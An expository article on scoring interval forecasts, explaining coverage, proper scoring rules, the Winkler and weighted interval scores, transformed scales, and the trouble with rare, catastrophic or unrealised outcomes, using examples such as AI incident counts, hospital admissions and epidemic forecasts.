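# Scoring interval forecasts when outcomes are rare, unrealised or catastrophic

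## What an interval forecast claims and what a score must do

An interval forecast gives a range for an unknown quantity and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) lists competitions on energy, retail sales and COVID-19 whose organisers asked for such forecasts. A range shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single best guess does not, but it is harder to grade. If the outcome is 430, a guess of 400 is off by 30, but a range of 350 to 700 and a range of zero to a million are both right. Statisticians grade interval forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that take a forecast and an outcome and return a number.

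The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI systems, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a forecaster says she is 90% sure that the database will record between 350 and 700 incidents for 2027. The nominal level of her interval is 90%. This level is usually written 1 − α, so here α = 0.1, the probability she gives to a count outside the interval. The width of the interval is 700 − 350 = 350. If she puts 5% of her probability below 350 and 5% above 700, then 350 is her 5% quantile (the value with 5% of the probability below it) and 700 is her 95% quantile.

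Even this forecast needs a question that names the database to be used and the date on which someone will check it. The number of incidents depends heavily on who is counting. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in a single month at the start of 2026. The number also depends on when the count is read, because databases add events late. Editors at the AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 records between February and April 2026, some of them for older events that they had missed. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns for this reason that totals for past years keep changing.

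### Coverage and calibration

A grader cannot tell from one outcome whether 90% was the right probability to state. If the count for 2027 is 820, the forecaster may have been careless or unlucky. Over many forecasts, the grader can compute her coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside her intervals. She is calibrated if her coverage matches her nominal level, so that about 90 in every 100 of her 90% intervals contain the outcome.

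People often seem to choose a range with little regard for the probability they attach to it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Developers who had to be 90% confident gave intervals no wider than those who had to be 75% or 50% confident.

Coverage is also a noisy measure. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues twenty independent 90% intervals has about a 12% chance that all twenty will contain the outcome. Counts add a further complication because their probability is concentrated on separate values. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of a quantity that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four different intervals qualify as the correct 80% interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and their true coverage ranges from 80% for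 [1, 2] to 100% for [0, 3]. So with count data, coverage above the nominal level does not prove that a forecaster made her intervals too wide.

### A future count and an unknown rate

The forecast for 2027 concerns a number that someone will eventually record. Many published intervals are for quantities that nobody ever observes, such as the underlying rate at which incidents occur. In *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) explain that inferential statistics use a sample to estimate features of a population, while a prediction interval gives the range to expect in a future sample. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *Prediction Interval*, an article on replication studies, describes the mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval for a correlation as the range in which 95% of replications will fall.

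The difference in width can be large. Suppose incidents arrived independently at a steady average of 400 a year. A forecaster who knew that rate perfectly could give it an interval of zero width. To be 90% sure of next year's count, she would need a range of roughly 367 to 433, because the count would still vary by chance. The range of 350 to 700 is about five times as wide, and most of the extra width comes from not knowing the rate, including how fast it is growing and how hard people will look for incidents.

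When events are rare, the interval for the rate and the interval for the count may not overlap. Suppose a kind of accident happens on average once in fifty years, a rate of 0.02 a year. The chance of no accident next year is about 98%, so the 90% interval for next year's count is [0, 0], which does not contain the rate.

The distinction matters for grading because scoring requires an outcome. An observed count of 431 can be scored directly against an interval for the count, but not against an interval for the rate, since a rate of 410 or 450 could easily produce 431 incidents.

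### Why coverage alone is a bad grade

A forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can still have a perfect calibration record for 90% intervals. On nine questions out of ten he gives the whole number line, which always contains the outcome. On the tenth he gives a single impossible value, such as exactly −5 incidents, which never does. His coverage is 90% whatever the subject, but his intervals give no information about the outcomes.

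Statisticians know versions of this trick well. *HappyMap* (2023) describes one that gives the whole real line in most cases and the single point 0 in the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes one that gives either the whole line or the empty set, and dismisses the result as "meaningless as it reveals no information about the data". *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) treats coverage by itself as only a feasibility constraint, since the set of all possible outcomes always satisfies it.

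Stricter tests of coverage don't reliably stop this forecaster. Christoffersen's test requires hits and misses to occur in the right proportion and in no predictable order, but he can pass it by choosing at random when to give an absurd answer. Requiring the right coverage for each kind of case separately catches him if he always gives the absurd answer to the same kind of question, but not if he chooses at random, because he then has 90% coverage on every kind. A still stricter requirement is the right coverage in every individual case, whatever process generates the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that when cases vary continuously, so that no exact case has a positive chance of recurring, any method that guarantees this produces ranges with infinite expected width, which makes it as uninformative as the forecaster's trick.

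A method can meet its coverage target by sometimes giving infinitely wide ranges, even when no one is trying to cheat. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) compares methods that put a range around a model's daily forecast of a share price and adjust it after each hit or miss. The target was 95% coverage. On American Express shares, one established method covered 95.6% of days, but its average width was infinite. Methods of this family keep a running value for the permitted rate of misses, and when that value drops below zero the range becomes infinite, which happened here on at least a tenth of the days. The paper's new method covered only 93.2% of days, with an average width of 14.8. A grader who looked at coverage alone would have preferred the method with the infinite ranges. Liu and colleagues call coverage alone "a meaningless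 metric", which seems fair on this evidence.

### Why width alone is no better

Grading by width alone also fails, because the narrowest interval is a single point. A forecaster who wants the best grade would name one number every time and almost always be wrong.

The simplest score that penalises width and rewards hits can favour false certainty, as Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues show in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018). The penalty is λ times the interval's width, minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome. The grader chooses λ, and a lower penalty is better. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The single point {0} has no width and practically never hits, so its expected penalty is 0. The correct 90% interval has width 3.29σ and hits nine times in ten, so its expected penalty is 3.29λσ − 0.9. With λ = 0.2 and σ = 1,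 this is −0.24, which is better than the single point's penalty. If σ doubles to 2, it rises to +0.42, which is worse. The more uncertain the quantity, the more a forecaster gains by feigning certainty. Askanazi and colleagues call this Casella's paradox, after one of the statisticians who first described it.

Another common procedure is to discard every forecaster whose coverage falls short of the nominal level and then prefer the one with the narrowest intervals. This stops infinite intervals from winning. But Askanazi and colleagues object that it treats slight undercoverage as total failure and cannot rank two forecasters who both fall short. In practice, most forecasters' coverage is slightly below or above the nominal level. A grader therefore needs a single score that penalises both width and misses, in sensible proportion.

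### Proper scores

Statisticians require that a score make honesty the forecaster's best strategy. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and to McCarthy, who stated the condition clearly in 1956.

The condition concerns the expected score, which is the average penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes that an incident has a 10% chance of happening, and her penalty is the gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the incident happens, 0 if it does not). If she states 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she states 0%, it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, so she does better by denying the risk than by reporting what she believes. Brier's score squares the gap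 instead. Her expected penalty is then 0.09 if she states 10% and 0.10 if she states 0%, and no other answer does better than 10%.

In general, let F be the distribution that the forecaster believes, let r* be the report that follows from F, and let r be any other report. A score S, with lower values better, is proper if

E_F[S(r*, Y)] ≤ E_F[S(r, Y)],

where Y is the outcome and E_F is the average over outcomes weighted by F. It is strictly proper if only reports that follow from F reach the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel apply the condition to reports of a whole distribution. Brehmer and Gneiting apply the same condition to reports of an interval, and call a score that meets it "consistent". Some older work, including an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery, makes higher scores better and turns the inequality round.

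Propriety is a guarantee about average scores. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the manual for the scoringrules software package, explains that luck can favour the worse forecaster on a single question, so graders compare average scores over many questions. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing between proper scores therefore requires deciding which errors matter most.

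There is also the question of which interval the forecaster should report, because "90%" does not settle it. Three kinds are in use:

- The central interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile, with equal probability beyond each end.
- The shortest interval is the narrowest range that holds at least the nominal probability.
- The modal interval fixes the width in advance and is the range of that width with the highest probability of containing the outcome.

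For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the central and shortest intervals coincide. For a quantity whose most likely values lie near zero, such as the cost of a random accident, the shortest interval starts at zero and the central one starts above it. A grader who does not say which kind she wants may penalise a forecaster for giving a good interval of another kind. The choice also limits the available scores. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that proper scores exist for central and modal intervals, but that none exists for shortest intervals over the ranges of distributions that matter in practice. The usual choice is the central interval with the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to the size of any miss.

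### Rare, catastrophic, unrealised

All of these scores take an outcome as input, and they guarantee honesty only if the forecaster expects that outcome to be observed and to count. Three separate problems can undermine this guarantee.

Events are rare when the grader sees every outcome and nearly all of them are zero. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant next year at 2% and another puts it at 0.2%. Although their estimates differ by a factor of ten, both give [0, 0] as their central 90% interval, so they get the same mark every year from any score based on the intervals, including in the year of the accident.

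An interval forecast does not show how large a catastrophe could be. A forecaster who gives a central 90% interval of 1 to 40 million dollars for next year's flood losses leaves a 5% chance of something worse, but her interval is the same whether she thinks those worse losses would be around 60 million or 6 billion. If the forecast is meant to help decide how high to build a sea wall, the losses that matter are the ones above the interval. A large enough catastrophe can also end the scoring, by closing the institution that keeps the record or killing the people who run it, so a forecaster who cares only about her score loses nothing by ignoring that possibility.

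An outcome is unrealised if nobody has observed it. The date may be decades away, the organisers may have annulled the question (closed it without an outcome), or the forecast may have depended on a condition that was never met. The forecast then has no score, and if the missing outcomes differ systematically from the rest, the average score on the remaining questions is misleading.

These three problems can occur separately. Flood losses can be catastrophic in a region where some flooding happens every year, and a harmless fault can be rare. Next quarter's car sales are neither rare nor catastrophic, but a question about them goes unrealised if the statistics office stops publishing the figure. More years of data would eventually distinguish the two forecasters at the chemical plant if they stated probabilities instead of intervals, but would not help to score a question whose condition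 has already failed.

One forecast can nevertheless have all three. In a hypothetical example, a company is deciding whether to let an AI system run a regional power grid, and it asks a forecaster how many deaths the system would cause in its first year. She thinks there is a 96% chance of none, a 3% chance of between one and ten, and a 1% chance of about 5,000. Her central 90% interval is [0, 0], but her expected number of deaths is about 50, almost all of it from the 1% chance that the interval leaves out. A rival who sees no danger gives the same interval. If the company cancels the plan, perhaps because of her forecast, neither forecaster gets a score. If it goes ahead, the most likely result is zero deaths and a perfect score for both. If the disaster happens, both receive the same enormous penalty.

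## The Winkler interval score

The formula for the Winkler score (IS) of an interval from a to b has three cases, depending on where the outcome y falls:

IS = (b − a) + (2/α)(a − y) if y is below a,

IS = (b − a) if y lies between a and b,

IS = (b − a) + (2/α)(y − b) if y is above b.

Lower scores are better. Suppose a hospital asks how many flu patients it will admit tomorrow, and a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 4 to 16. Here α = 0.1, so 2/α = 20. If the hospital admits 10 patients, her score is the width, 12. If it admits 20, the outcome is 4 above her interval and her score is 12 + 20 × 4 = 92. The score has the same unit as the outcome, in this case patients.

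A more cautious forecaster who gives 0 to 25 scores 25 in both cases. If the hospital admits 20 patients on one day in twenty and about 10 on the others, the narrower interval does better, with an average score of 16, but if it admits 20 on one day in five, that average rises to 28 and the wider interval does better. A forecaster also can't do well by giving the whole number line on nine questions out of ten, because each of those intervals has infinite width and so an infinite score.

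Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, trace the score to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). Winkler treated the choice of an interval as a decision problem with a loss function. He assumed that the loss from a wide interval and the loss from missing the outcome could be added, as Landon and Singpurwalla (2007) explain in *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) presented the score as part of the general theory of proper scoring rules, and organisers of large forecasting competitions have since adopted versions of it.

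### Why honest quantiles are the best report

The proof that the score is proper needs only basic calculus. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less, and suppose that F is continuous with density f. Her expected score for the interval [a, b] is

E = (b − a) + (2/α) ∫ (a − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − b) f(y) dy,

where the first integral runs over all outcomes below a and the second over all outcomes above b.

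Now let her raise the lower end a by a tiny amount. The width falls at a rate of 1. The interval now misses every outcome below a by slightly more, and those outcomes have a total probability of F(a), so the expected penalty rises at a rate of (2/α)F(a). The few outcomes that the move newly excludes add nothing at this rate, because the interval misses them by a distance close to zero. Therefore

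∂E/∂a = −1 + (2/α)F(a),

which is zero when F(a) = α/2. Raising the upper end b widens the interval but reduces the penalty for every outcome above it:

∂E/∂b = 1 − (2/α)(1 − F(b)),

which is zero when F(b) = 1 − α/2. The second derivatives are (2/α)f(a) and (2/α)f(b), which are never negative, and neither end appears in the other's equation. The solution is therefore a minimum. If the density is positive around both quantiles, it is the only one, and the score is strictly proper.

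The forecaster who gave 350 to 700 incidents for 2027 put 5% of her probability below 350. Raising the lower end to 351 would reduce the width by one point for certain and add about 20 points to the penalty with a probability of 5%, which is one point on average, so she would gain nothing. If she raised it further, the probability below the lower end would exceed 5%, and each step would add more to the average penalty than it took off the width. Lowering it from 350 would add more width than it removed in average penalties.

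This argument works only if the expected score is finite, so Brehmer and Gneiting state the result for distributions with a finite mean. Some heavy-tailed distributions don't have a finite mean, and under them every bounded interval has an infinite expected score.

When the outcome is a count, several intervals can tie for the best expected score. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example of a count from 0 to 3, all four correct 80% intervals have an expected score of exactly 3. The interval [1, 2] has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2, while [0, 3] has a width of 3 and no penalty. No proper score can enforce an instruction such as "if several intervals are correct, give the shortest", because every correct report must get the same expected score.

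### The price of a miss

The factor 2/α makes the probability held by the forecaster's best interval match the nominal level. Suppose the penalty is k points per unit missed instead. The derivative of the expected score with respect to a becomes −1 + kF(a), so the best lower end is the 1/k quantile. By the same reasoning, the best upper end is the 1 − 1/k quantile. The best interval then holds a probability of 1 − 2/k, whatever level the grader asked for.

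| Charge per unit missed (k) | Best lower end | Best upper end | Probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | median | median | 0% |
| 4 | 25% quantile | 75% quantile | 50% |
| 10 | 10% quantile | 90% quantile | 80% |
| 20 | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | 90% |
| 40 | 2.5% quantile | 97.5% quantile | 95% |

If a grader asks for 90% intervals but penalises misses by only 10 points per unit outside the interval, forecasters trying to score well will report 80% intervals. A penalty of 40 will produce 95% intervals. With a penalty of 2 or less, a forecaster does best to report only her median.

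If the penalties for outcomes below and above the interval differ, each penalty determines the best position for its own end. A health authority that fears surges more than lulls might penalise forecasters 20 points for each unit an outcome falls below the interval and 40 for each unit above it. Forecasters would then do best to report the interval from the 5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, which holds 92.5% of the probability and is not central.

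Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, derive the same quantiles from how a user would trade precision against error. They measure imprecision by half the interval's width, and error by how far the true value falls outside the interval. If one unit of half-width is as bad as α units of distance, the best interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. So someone who asks for 90% intervals and grades them with the Winkler score treats a miss of one unit as equivalent to 20 units of width, or 200 units for 99% intervals.

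Few people seem to choose a level with such costs in mind. Landon and Singpurwalla cite the economist Clive Granger's observation that academic writers use 95% intervals almost exclusively, while practical forecasters seem to prefer 50%. They propose deriving the level from the costs instead, and give the example of a university that must reserve money for returning second-year students. A wide interval ties up funds, and a narrow one risks bad budgeting. They set the cost of a width d at √d and the cost of a miss at the square of its size, divided by 40 for outcomes above the interval and by 10 for outcomes below. For a normal forecast with a mean of 2,140 students and a variance of 396, the total expected cost was lowest at a width of 62 students, which corresponds to 88% coverage. The cost functions were only illustrative. The method also kept the interval centred on the mean, although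 shifting it slightly downwards would have lowered the expected cost, because misses below the interval cost more.

The best interval to report depends on how the penalty for a miss changes with distance, as well as on its size. Suppose a miss adds a flat penalty c, however far away the outcome lies, and each unit of width adds a penalty of one point. Rice and colleagues show that the best report then includes every value whose probability density exceeds 1/c. This explains Casella's paradox, in which a forecaster gains by pretending to be certain about a very uncertain quantity. In the example given earlier, each unit of width subtracted 0.2 from the score and a hit added 1, so a value was worth including only if its density exceeded 0.2. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 has a peak density of 0.1995, so no value is worth including and the forecaster names a single point.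 Even with a standard deviation of 1, her best interval is the mean plus or minus 1.18, which holds only 76% of the probability.

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied the problem for losses that add volume and coverage in this way, and suggested using a different kind of loss. According to an explanation that Rice and colleagues credit to Berger, the problem arises because width can grow without limit while the penalty for a miss cannot. The Winkler score avoids this because its penalty grows with the distance missed. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the correct 90% interval has an expected score of about 4.1σ, compared with about 16σ for a single point at the mean. Both scores are proportional to σ, so the single point scores worse however uncertain the outcome is.

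### A sum of two quantile scores

Since a central interval consists of two quantiles, a grader can also score each end as a separate forecast. The standard score for a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, often called the pinball loss, is

τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q,

(1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below.

For a 95% quantile forecast q, the score rises by 0.95 for each unit the outcome is above q and by 0.05 for each unit it is below. A forecaster who wants a low average score therefore sets q high enough that the outcome exceeds it only one time in twenty.

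The Winkler score is 2/α times the sum of the quantile score of a at level α/2 and the quantile score of b at level 1 − α/2. If the outcome y is inside the interval, the sum is (α/2)(y − a) + (α/2)(b − y), and multiplying by 2/α gives b − a. If y is below a, the sum is (1 − α/2)(a − y) + (α/2)(b − y), and multiplying by 2/α gives (2/α)(a − y) + (b − a). The case where y is above b works the same way.

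For the hospital forecast of 4 to 16 and an outcome of 20, the quantile score is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 for the lower end and 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 for the upper end. Their sum is 4.6, which multiplied by 20 gives 92, as before. Reporting the two parts separately shows that the upper end accounts for 76 of the 92 points.

### Changing the scale

The Winkler score belongs to a large family. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general form

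S = w₁(1{y ≤ a} − α/2)(g₁(a) − g₁(y)) + w₂(1{y ≤ b} − (1 − α/2))(g₂(b) − g₂(y)),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, w₁ and w₂ are positive weights, and g₁ and g₂ are increasing functions. Under mild technical conditions, every strictly proper score for central intervals is equivalent to one of this form. Two scores are equivalent here if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Setting both weights to 2/α and both functions to g(x) = x gives the Winkler score.

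If both functions are the same g and both weights are 2/α, the formula is the Winkler score computed after applying g to the outcome and to both ends of the interval. The score is still proper because an increasing function preserves the order of values. If 5% of the probability lies below 350, then 5% lies below g(350) on the new scale, so the best report is the same interval as before. The choice of g does change the penalty for each error. A g that rises steeply at high values gives more weight to differences among them, and one that is flat above some cap ignores differences beyond it.

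The logarithm is the most common alternative for positive quantities. The width becomes log(b/a), and an outcome above the interval adds (2/α) log(y/b), so the penalty for a miss depends on the ratio between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval. The interval of 4 to 16 has a log width of 1.39. An outcome of 32 is twice the upper end and an outcome of 2 is half the lower end, so both score 1.39 + 20 × 0.69 = 15.25. On the original scale, 32 scores 332 and 2 scores only 52.

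Scale matters most when a grader averages over quantities of very different size. Suppose a second forecast is 4,000 to 16,000 and the outcome is 32,000. Its Winkler score is 332,000, a thousand times the hospital forecast's score, although the proportional error is the same. The hospital forecast therefore has almost no effect on a plain average of the two. When the score is computed on logarithms, both forecasts score 15.25.

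People who score epidemic forecasts disagree about whether large quantities should dominate the score. Bracher and colleagues think they should, and give the example that a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, reply that scoring this way gives little weight to predicting an upswing while numbers are still low.

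They also argue for the log scale from the way epidemics grow. Suppose 100 weekly cases grow exponentially at a rate of 0.2 a week and reach 223 after four weeks. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.1 would have predicted 149, about 70 too few, and one who assumed 0.3 would have predicted 332, about 110 too many. Both misjudged the growth rate by the same amount, but the one who underestimated it scores better on the original scale. On the log scale their errors are equal. If the standard deviation of a quantity is proportional to its mean, taking logarithms also makes a perfect forecaster's expected score roughly the same for large and small quantities. For counts whose variance equals their mean, taking square roots does this instead.

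Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams, after adding 1 to every number (since zero has no logarithm) and taking logs. This changed the ranking of the models. Models that missed the start of an upswing fared worse, and models that failed to predict the fall after a peak fared better. An organiser should therefore announce the scoring scale before the forecasts come in, because choosing it afterwards would let the organiser influence which model wins.

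Dividing each error by the outcome makes the score improper, although it looks like a simpler way to measure relative error. Suppose an outcome is 4 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%. The median, 4, is the best single guess under absolute error. If the grader divides each error by the outcome, a guess of 4 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 3/1 = 1.2 and a guess of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, so the forecaster does better to guess low. Bracher and colleagues warn against this score, the mean absolute percentage error, because it rewards neither the median nor the mean.

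### When the Winkler score is the only choice

Brehmer and Gneiting asked which further requirements would narrow the family down to a single score. Three matter for their answer:

- Translation invariance means that adding the same number to the outcome and to both ends leaves the score unchanged.
- Positive homogeneity means that a change of unit, say from metres to centimetres, multiplies every score by the same factor as the numbers themselves.
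- Symmetry means that reversing the sign of the outcome and the interval leaves the score unchanged, so that misses above and below count alike.

They prove that symmetry combined with translation invariance leaves only the Winkler score, up to equivalence. Symmetry combined with positive homogeneity does the same if the score is also differentiable. Symmetry alone leaves many scores available. Translation invariance means that shifting everything by the same amount never changes the score, so g(a) − g(y) can depend only on the distance between a and y. An increasing function with this property must be a straight line, and symmetry then makes the penalties at the two ends equal.

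These requirements suit some quantities better than others. Translation invariance is natural for Celsius temperatures, whose zero is arbitrary. It is also convenient for forecasts one week ahead because, as Bracher and colleagues point out, a team gets the same score whether it predicts next week's new deaths or the total to date. But for incident counts or sums of money, zero means none, and going from 1 to 11 may matter far more than going from 1,001 to 1,011. Anyone who thinks it does has rejected translation invariance. Scoring on the log scale also violates positive homogeneity, because changing the unit leaves log scores unchanged. The uniqueness result is therefore a good reason to prefer the Winkler score for quantities where equal distances are equally important, but it doesn't show that the score is the right choice for counts.

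### Shortest and modal intervals

All these scores are for central intervals. The shortest interval that holds 90% of the probability is not elicitable, which means that, over broad classes of distributions, no score makes the true shortest interval the unique best report.

An example that Brehmer and Gneiting take from Frongillo and Kash shows why. Take α = 0.1 and two distributions. The first spreads 90% of its probability evenly over 0 to 1, and the second spreads 90% evenly over 0 to 2. Both spread the remaining 10% evenly over 2 to 5. The shortest 90% intervals are [0, 1] for the first and [0, 2] for the second. Suppose the forecaster gives the first distribution a 99% probability of being right and the second 1%. The interval [0, 1] holds only 89.55% of her combined probability, so her shortest 90% interval is [0, 2]. It would still be [0, 2] for any other positive probability she gave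 the second distribution.

Suppose some score did make the true shortest interval the unique best report. [0, 1] would then have to score better than [0, 2] on average under the first distribution and worse under the second, say by one point in each case. A forecaster who gives the second distribution a probability of 25% would average over the two and expect [0, 1] to score better by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, but her true shortest interval is [0, 2]. Other margins would change the break-even probability without removing the contradiction, since [0, 1] still has the better expected score if the second distribution is unlikely enough.

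Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to much broader classes, including one for counts. They leave open whether a special score exists for distributions with positive density everywhere, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

A forecaster who mistakenly reports her shortest interval instead of her central one gets a worse expected Winkler score when the two differ. If the outcome follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the central 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 and has an expected score of 3.97. The shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to 2.30 and has an expected score of 4.30, about 8% worse, although it is narrower and has the same coverage.

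The modal interval, which has a fixed width and the highest possible chance of containing the outcome, is elicitable. Its score is −1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this score is essentially unique. Counting hits works here because the organiser sets the width, so the forecaster cannot raise coverage by widening the interval. But the position of a modal interval reveals little about how uncertain the forecaster is. In an early experiment, reported in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler had forecasters give intervals of variable and of fixed width for the day's highest or lowest temperature.

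### The weighted interval score

A single 90% interval leaves open where inside it the outcome is most likely to fall. Organisers can ask for more detail by requesting a median and several central intervals, and then combine the scores. The weighted interval score for a median m and K intervals at levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α_K is

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) × IS_k] / (K + ½),

where IS_k is the Winkler score of the k-th interval. The score is proper for any non-negative weights. The usual weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the penalty, so one unit missed adds one point at every level before the division.

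Suppose the hospital forecaster adds a median of 9 and a 50% interval of 7 to 12 to her 90% interval of 4 to 16, and the hospital admits 20 patients. Her median is off by 11, which contributes 5.5. The 50% interval has a Winkler score of 5 + 4 × 8 = 37, which contributes 0.25 × 37 = 9.25. The 90% interval contributes 0.05 × 92 = 4.6. The total is 19.35, and dividing by 2.5 gives 7.74. If she had claimed to be certain of 9, both intervals would have collapsed to that point and her score would have been worse, at 11, the absolute error.

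With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for a whole distribution. That score is the integral over all x of (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})², where F(x) is the forecaster's cumulative probability at x and 1{x ≥ y} is the cumulative probability that someone who knew the outcome y would give. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores on 26 models from the 2016/17 FluSight challenge, the influenza forecasting competition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found almost perfect agreement using 23 quantiles.

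Epidemic forecasters adopted the weighted interval score partly because the logarithmic score they had used before did not suit the forecasts collected for COVID-19. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. FluSight had asked for probabilities over fixed bins, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic nobody knew what range of deaths the bins should cover. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub therefore asked for a median and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. These alone are not enough to compute the log score, especially when the outcome falls outside the widest interval. With more than 50 states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated team would face about one such outcome a week. The log score is also minus infinity if the forecaster gave the outcome no probability. FluSight cut it off at −10, and Bracher and colleagues note that this made it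 improper.

*Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, a 2022 survey, reports that the CDC and the Forecast Hub moved to interval scores. Bosse and colleagues list FluSight and hubs in Europe, and in Germany and Poland, as users of the weighted version. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* applies it to predictions made by people. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls it the de facto standard in the field. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses it with the same 11 levels as the Forecast Hub.

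The score is the sum of the interval's width, a penalty for predicting too low and a penalty for predicting too high. Bracher and colleagues used these parts to compare two FluSight models, KCDE and SARIMA, on forecasts one week ahead. KCDE's average score was 0.25 percentage points and SARIMA's was 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, so SARIMA's worse score came from its penalties. KCDE's 80% intervals contained every observation, and SARIMA's contained 88%. SARIMA therefore scored worse even though its coverage was closer to the nominal 80%.

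The weighted interval score and the log score can disagree about forecasts that miss badly. Bracher and colleagues compare two hypothetical forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. F has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and G has a mean of 80 and a narrower one. The hospital needs 190. F gets the better log score because its heavier tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. G gets the better weighted interval score because its quantiles lie closer to 190. Its score is 88.9 and F's is 105.3, where lower is better, according to the figures in their *Correction* (2022). A hospital that had prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was the more useful forecast that day.

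Because of this leniency, two FluSight models with fairly accurate central predictions but much too thin tails got good interval scores, even though their log scores were exceptionally poor. Bracher and colleagues accept that the log score may be more appropriate when a single misguided forecast has severe consequences. The Forecast Hub's format also stops at the 1% and 99% quantiles, so two teams that submit the same 23 quantiles get the same score, however much they disagree about the worst 1% of outcomes.

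## Rare events: when most outcomes are zero

For scoring purposes, an event is rare if the forecaster expects well under one occurrence in the scoring period. Rarity therefore depends on the length of the period and how many things the forecast covers. A serious house fire is rare for one household in one year but routine for a large city. AI incidents as a whole are not rare in this sense, though incidents of one severe kind may be.

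The standard model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. Suppose a forecaster expects μ events in a year. Divide the year into n short slots, each with an independent chance μ/n of an event. The chance of no event all year is (1 − μ/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−μ) as the slots get shorter. The chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

If a forecaster expects one event in 20 years, the annual mean μ is 0.05. Under a Poisson distribution, the chances in any year are then 95.12% for no event, 4.76% for one and 0.12% for more than one.

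The upper end of her central 90% interval is the smallest count with at least 95% of the probability at or below it. That count is zero whenever e^(−μ) is at least 0.95, or equivalently when μ is at most −ln 0.95, about 0.051. The lower end is zero too, so the interval is [0, 0]. A forecaster who expects one event in 20 years and one who expects one in 1,000 years both give this interval. Like the two forecasters at the chemical plant, they always tie, scoring 0 in a year without events and 20 per event in any other year. They tie because they report honestly, and the first forecaster would get a slightly worse expected score, 1.02 instead of 1.00, if she widened her interval to [0, 1]. The weighted interval score adds a median and narrower intervals, but these are all zero as well, so the forecasters still tie.

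Coverage doesn't help either. The first forecaster's interval has a true coverage of 95.1% and the second's 99.9%, against a nominal 90%. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that Christoffersen's coverage test, given enough data, will reject even a perfect forecast of this kind. Testing only for coverage below 90% avoids this problem but cannot detect an interval that is too wide. Comparing forecasters by average score remains valid for counts, as they add, but here the two forecasters tie.

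### Higher levels, longer periods, more units

At a nominal level of 99%, the interval is [0, 0] only if μ is at most 0.005, or one event in 200 years. The forecaster who expects one event in 20 years now gives [0, 1], and the one who expects one in 1,000 years still gives [0, 0]. They score 1 and 0 respectively in a year with no events, and 1 and 200 in a year with one event. The second forecaster does better in the long run if the event happens less than once in 200 years.

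But this only changes which forecasters tie. Those who expect one event in 250 years and those who expect one in 10,000 years both give [0, 0], and all those who expect between about one in 10 years and one in 200 years give [0, 1]. The organiser could raise the level to 99.9%, where the boundary is one event in 2,000 years. A single event outside the interval then adds 2,000 points, which dominates the average of a long series.

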